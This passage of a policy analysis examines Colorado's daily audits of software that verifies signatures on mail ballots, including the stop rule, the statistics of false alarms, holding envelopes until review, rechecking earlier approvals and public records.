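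The audit's finding doesn't prove who signed, but asking the voter often will. If the voter never received a ballot, the software's approval was almost certainly wrong. If the voter remembers signing on the hood of a car, that could explain an unusual signature, and the finding was probably a false alarm.

Under the Colorado Secretary of State's rules, a clerk who goes beyond mail and email to contact any voter about a disputed signature must try to reach every other voter with a disputed signature whose record has the same type of contact information. A phone call would be the quickest way to reach one voter, but it could commit the county to making hundreds more. A letter or an email doesn't trigger this requirement.

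It's also unclear whether the clerk can put the ballot through the cure procedure. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 1-7.5-107.3*, two judges examine a signature if a first judge refuses it or the software can't match it. If both refuse it, the clerk writes to the voter. That provision doesn't cover a signature the software matched and the auditors refused, and another part of the section treats any signature the software matches as verified. But the audit rule requires the judges to follow the statute's procedures, under which a refusal by both judges leads to a letter, so a clerk could reasonably defend either reading.

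Mesa County's clerk, Bobbie Gross, thinks a county can't reverse an approval made by a person. She told Hall and Leuallen that Colorado law "prohibits us from overturning a judge's decision". If an audit finds a signature that a judge shouldn't have accepted, she said, the county can only retrain the judge, move them to other work or let them go. The clerks' pilot audit also left the judges' original decisions in place.

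If software approvals are equally final, an audit can't keep a wrongly approved ballot out of the count, even when the envelope is still sealed. The secretary of state could settle whether they are by adding a sentence to the rule.

### Stopping the software

A county audits each of its machines separately, but if one fails its audit, the rule requires the county to stop "automated signature verification", not just its use of that machine. A county with two machines therefore apparently has to turn off both.

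People then have to check every signature. Some counties, such as Fremont County, already verify all signatures by hand, according to KSUT's *Colorado clerks working to calm public concern* (2024). A county that relies on software may not have enough staff to do this. In the invented county with 20,000 approvals a day, stopping the software would add 167 hours of work each day, which would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. In Mesa County, where the software approved about half of the early envelopes, stopping it would roughly double the number of signatures people had to check.

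Clerks must send the state an election plan at least 110 days before each election, and a good time to decide who would do this extra work would be while preparing that plan.

The extra work is justified if the software is faulty, but the judges can also be wrong. If two judges together reject one genuine signature in 1,000, a daily sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such error and stopping software that works correctly. The hypothetical county would rarely get through two days without a false stop. A county with a tenth as many approvals would review 100 a day, so it would have the same 63% chance over ten days.

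Stopping the software over a false alarm can also hurt voters. People would then examine 20,000 signatures that the software would have approved, and at the same error rate they could send letters to up to 20 voters a day asking them to prove that they signed.

In the clerks' pilot, auditors objected to acceptances about once in 400 reviews. If judges objected to software approvals at the same rate, a sample of 1,000 would stop the software 92% of the time. The real objection rate is probably lower, because software approves the easiest signatures and leaves the difficult ones to people.

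The chance of a false stop also depends on how the two judges work together. Suppose each judge doubts one genuine signature in 1,000, and they doubt different ones. If they decide independently, they will almost never refuse the same signature, and a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of causing a false stop. If each defers whenever the other has doubts, the chance is 86%.

Mesa County is closer to the second case. Gross said she had never seen a pair disagree when checking referred signatures. If one judge was uncomfortable, the pair had always rejected the signature, because the voter could still cure it. The county trains its judges to do this. That is sensible when a rejection leads to a letter to one voter, but judges who do the same in the audit could turn off the software for the whole county.

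### Allowing more than one error

The state could instead allow some refusals before a county has to stop. The table compares several limits for a daily sample of 1,000 from 20,000 approvals. It assumes that the judges recognize every wrong approval and refuse one genuine signature in 1,000.

| Refusals needed to stop the software | Chance of stopping perfect software on one day | Same chance over ten days | Chance of stopping on a day with 40 wrong approvals | Chance on a day with 200 |
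|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | Over 99% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 95% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 57% | 58% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 2% | 17% | 35% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 99% |

A limit of four would avoid most false stops and still catch a serious fault on the first day. But it would miss 40 wrong approvals on about two days in three. Colorado's limit of one is better at catching small problems, if the county can tolerate frequent stops.

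The right limit also depends on sample size, and a limit of one refusal suits small counties much better than large ones. A county that reviews 20 signatures a day has only a 2% chance of a false stop under the present rule. If it had to wait for four refusals, it could keep using the software after judges had refused three of the 20, or 15%.

A second sample would help a large county. After the first refusal, the county could keep every approved envelope sealed, review another 1,000 approvals, and stop the software if the two samples together contained at least five refusals. This rule would have about a 5% chance a day of stopping perfect software and about a 70% chance of stopping the software on a day with 40 wrong approvals. Both figures are better than those for a limit of three, and the county would do the extra reviews only on days when the first sample contained a refusal.

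Colorado's present rule has the practical advantage over all of these that the clerk can't explain away an embarrassing result in the middle of an election. A higher limit would keep that advantage only if the state set the number in advance.

### Holding the envelopes

An audit can keep a bad ballot out of the count only if the ballot is still in its envelope. Gross confirmed to Hall and Leuallen that her county can't retrieve a ballot once it has been separated from its envelope. Before counting, Colorado clerks must, as far as practicable, break the link between each batch of ballots and any batch number that could lead back to a voter. So once the county has opened an envelope, it may not even be able to narrow the search for the ballot to a few hundred.

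Colorado requires a sample every day but doesn't require counties to hold the approved envelopes until the sample has been reviewed. A county could open all 20,000 envelopes in the afternoon, review its sample the next morning and still comply with the rule. If the judges then found a forgery, their review would protect later ballots but come too late to stop the forged one.

The simplest solution is to keep each day's approved envelopes sealed until the judges finish their review. At 30 seconds per signature, one pair of judges would need more than eight hours to review 1,000 signatures, but four pairs could do it in just over two. The wait would be most inconvenient around election day, when people want results.

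A county in a hurry could release the envelopes in smaller groups. It might divide the day's approvals into ten trays of 2,000, review 100 signatures from each tray, and open that tray's envelopes if all 100 passed. This would take one pair of reviewers 50 minutes per tray.

Releasing trays one at a time is faster than holding the whole day's envelopes but gives less protection. Suppose each tray contains four of the 40 wrong approvals, and after the first refusal staff recheck every envelope that is still sealed. If they recognize every wrong approval they see, the county would catch about 25 of the 40 on average by releasing trays one at a time, and about 35 by holding the day's envelopes. If it opened envelopes without waiting for the audit, it might catch none.

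All these figures assume that the clerk may withdraw a ballot after the audit, which Colorado's rule leaves unclear.

### Going back over earlier approvals

Colorado's rule doesn't require a county to re-examine signatures that the software approved before failing the audit. This is a serious gap, because the audit sample leaves out 95% of those signatures.

For example, a county's software might approve 2,000 signatures a day, including four written by somebody other than the voter, and the judges might first catch one on the sixth day. By then the software has approved 12,000 signatures, about 24 of them wrongly, and the judges have checked 600. Checking the other 11,400 would take one person 95 hours.

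The check is worth doing even if most of those ballots are already out of their envelopes. It can find voters who don't know someone else used their ballot, and it gives the district attorney evidence. It also shows whether there were enough wrong approvals to matter in a close race, although nobody could tell which candidate gained from them.

Mesa County's recheck after the ballot thefts of 2024 had covered about 18,000 envelopes when Gross described it. At 30 seconds each, that would take one person 150 hours. The recheck didn't follow a failed software audit, but it shows that a county can review this many envelopes during an election.

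A county should finish the check before it adds the election's signatures to voters' records. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's December 2025 amendments, the county must add them within 45 days after election day, or sooner if signature checks for another mail election begin before then. The requirement covers every accepted envelope, with no exception for signatures that auditors rejected, so a clerk who follows it literally could add a forgery to a voter's record after two judges have spotted it.

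### Finding the cause and restarting

The county can save time by finding out why the software approved the signature, because the cause suggests which other approvals to check first.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Earlier approvals to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty camera lens | Blurred images from the same machine | Everything it photographed while the images were poor |
| Threshold too low | The refused signature scored just above it | Approvals with similar or lower scores |
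| Change to the software | Maintenance log | Everything the software approved after the change |
| Bad reference signature | An image in the voter's record that belongs to someone else | The voter's household, and other records scanned at the same time |
| Deliberate forgery | Similar handwriting on other envelopes | Envelopes from the same address, drop box or mail route, whatever their scores |

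Colorado counties should already have some of this evidence, because they must log everyone who services the software, when and why. The county should also save the score, the threshold and the reference image the software used, since any of these could change before someone investigates.

A false alarm is harder to deal with. The rule requires the county and the state to "identify the issue and implement a solution", but if the voter really signed the envelope, the software may not need fixing. The county could still raise the threshold to show that it had done something. After a few false alarms, the threshold could be so high that the software approved very few signatures.

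Colorado's two audits also have slightly different conditions for restarting the software. If the software fails the test at the start of an election, the clerk may not use it again until the county and the state have found and fixed the problem. The daily rule requires them to work on the problem together but doesn't expressly ban using the software before it is fixed. The safer reading is that both rules require a fix first, although a clerk could argue that the daily rule lets the software run during the investigation. Running it then would defeat much of the purpose of stopping it.

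Neither rule gives the secretary of state a deadline to respond. If the office took a week, a county might be unable to use the software for much of the voting period because of one untidy signature.

Before restarting automated approvals, a county should at least repeat the 150-envelope test, add some known forgeries, and run the refused signature through the software again. If one in every 500 of the software's approvals were wrong, a test of 150 approvals would miss the problem 74% of the time. After restarting, the county could review 10% of approvals instead of 5% for the first few days.

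### Reports and public records

The secretary of state should hear about a failure immediately, but a full report on the audited ballots isn't due until 90 days after election day. That is far too late to help voters, who have only until the eighth day after the election to cure a signature. The report could still show how many signatures each county reviewed and how many the judges refused, which are the numbers needed to estimate an error rate.

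Neither the completed reports nor the blank form seems to be available online. No published account seems to describe a Colorado county stopping its software after a failed audit. Counties notify the state and not the public, so the lack of one isn't strong evidence that no county has had to stop.

The rule doesn't require counties to publish the judges' signed audit reports. Counties keep a separate log of signatures that a pair of judges rejected, with the voter's name and the outcome but no image of the signature. After each election, they also tell the secretary of state how many envelopes with disputed signatures they sent to the district attorney. Neither the log nor this count tracks the software's approvals, so someone who wants to know how the software performed should ask for the audit reports or the 90-day report.

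Even the audit reports may not give a court enough evidence. A judge would need images of both signatures and a record of who or what accepted the match to decide whether the software wrongly approved a particular signature, and the number of approvals, reviews and refusals to decide whether it was generally unreliable. The Nevada judge who heard the Trump campaign's case in 2020 found no evidence of any error by Clark County's software. Nevada didn't yet require daily audits, which could have provided evidence for either side.

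### When the audit never finds anything

In *Is signature verification of mail-in ballots valid?*, an opinion piece about Colorado, Cooper claims that county audits of signature software "have not found any issues", but gives no source. The audits Cooper describes take place after an election, when it's too late to withdraw a ballot.

The claim may still be true, possibly because the software is accurate or because the samples are too small to catch wrong approvals, as they would be in a county that reviews only 20 approvals in an election.

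If a county's judges review thousands of software-approved signatures and find no wrong approvals, the sample is large enough to show that they hardly ever reject a signature the software approved, as with Nevada's review teams. This is either because they are good at recognizing genuine signatures or because they are too lenient.

The stop rule could make the judges lenient. If two judges know that an objection will turn off the software and leave their colleagues with thousands of extra envelopes to check, they may accept a doubtful signature.

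Standards may also differ between counties. In October 2024, clerks were still working on a pilot project to standardize how they evaluate signature judges' reliability, according to CPR News' *Clerks across Colorado working to calm public concern*.

A clerk can test whether the judges are too lenient by secretly adding a few known forgeries to the audit sample and leaving them out of the official result. If the clerk adds five, a pair of judges who recognize half of such forgeries would miss all five only 3% of the time. If the judges miss all five, the clerk should also doubt their earlier clean results.

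If reviewers catch most of the forgeries and have reviewed thousands of approvals without refusing one, the software is probably accurate. A small county would take much longer to reach that point. At 20 reviews per election, it would need 15 elections to review even 300 signatures.
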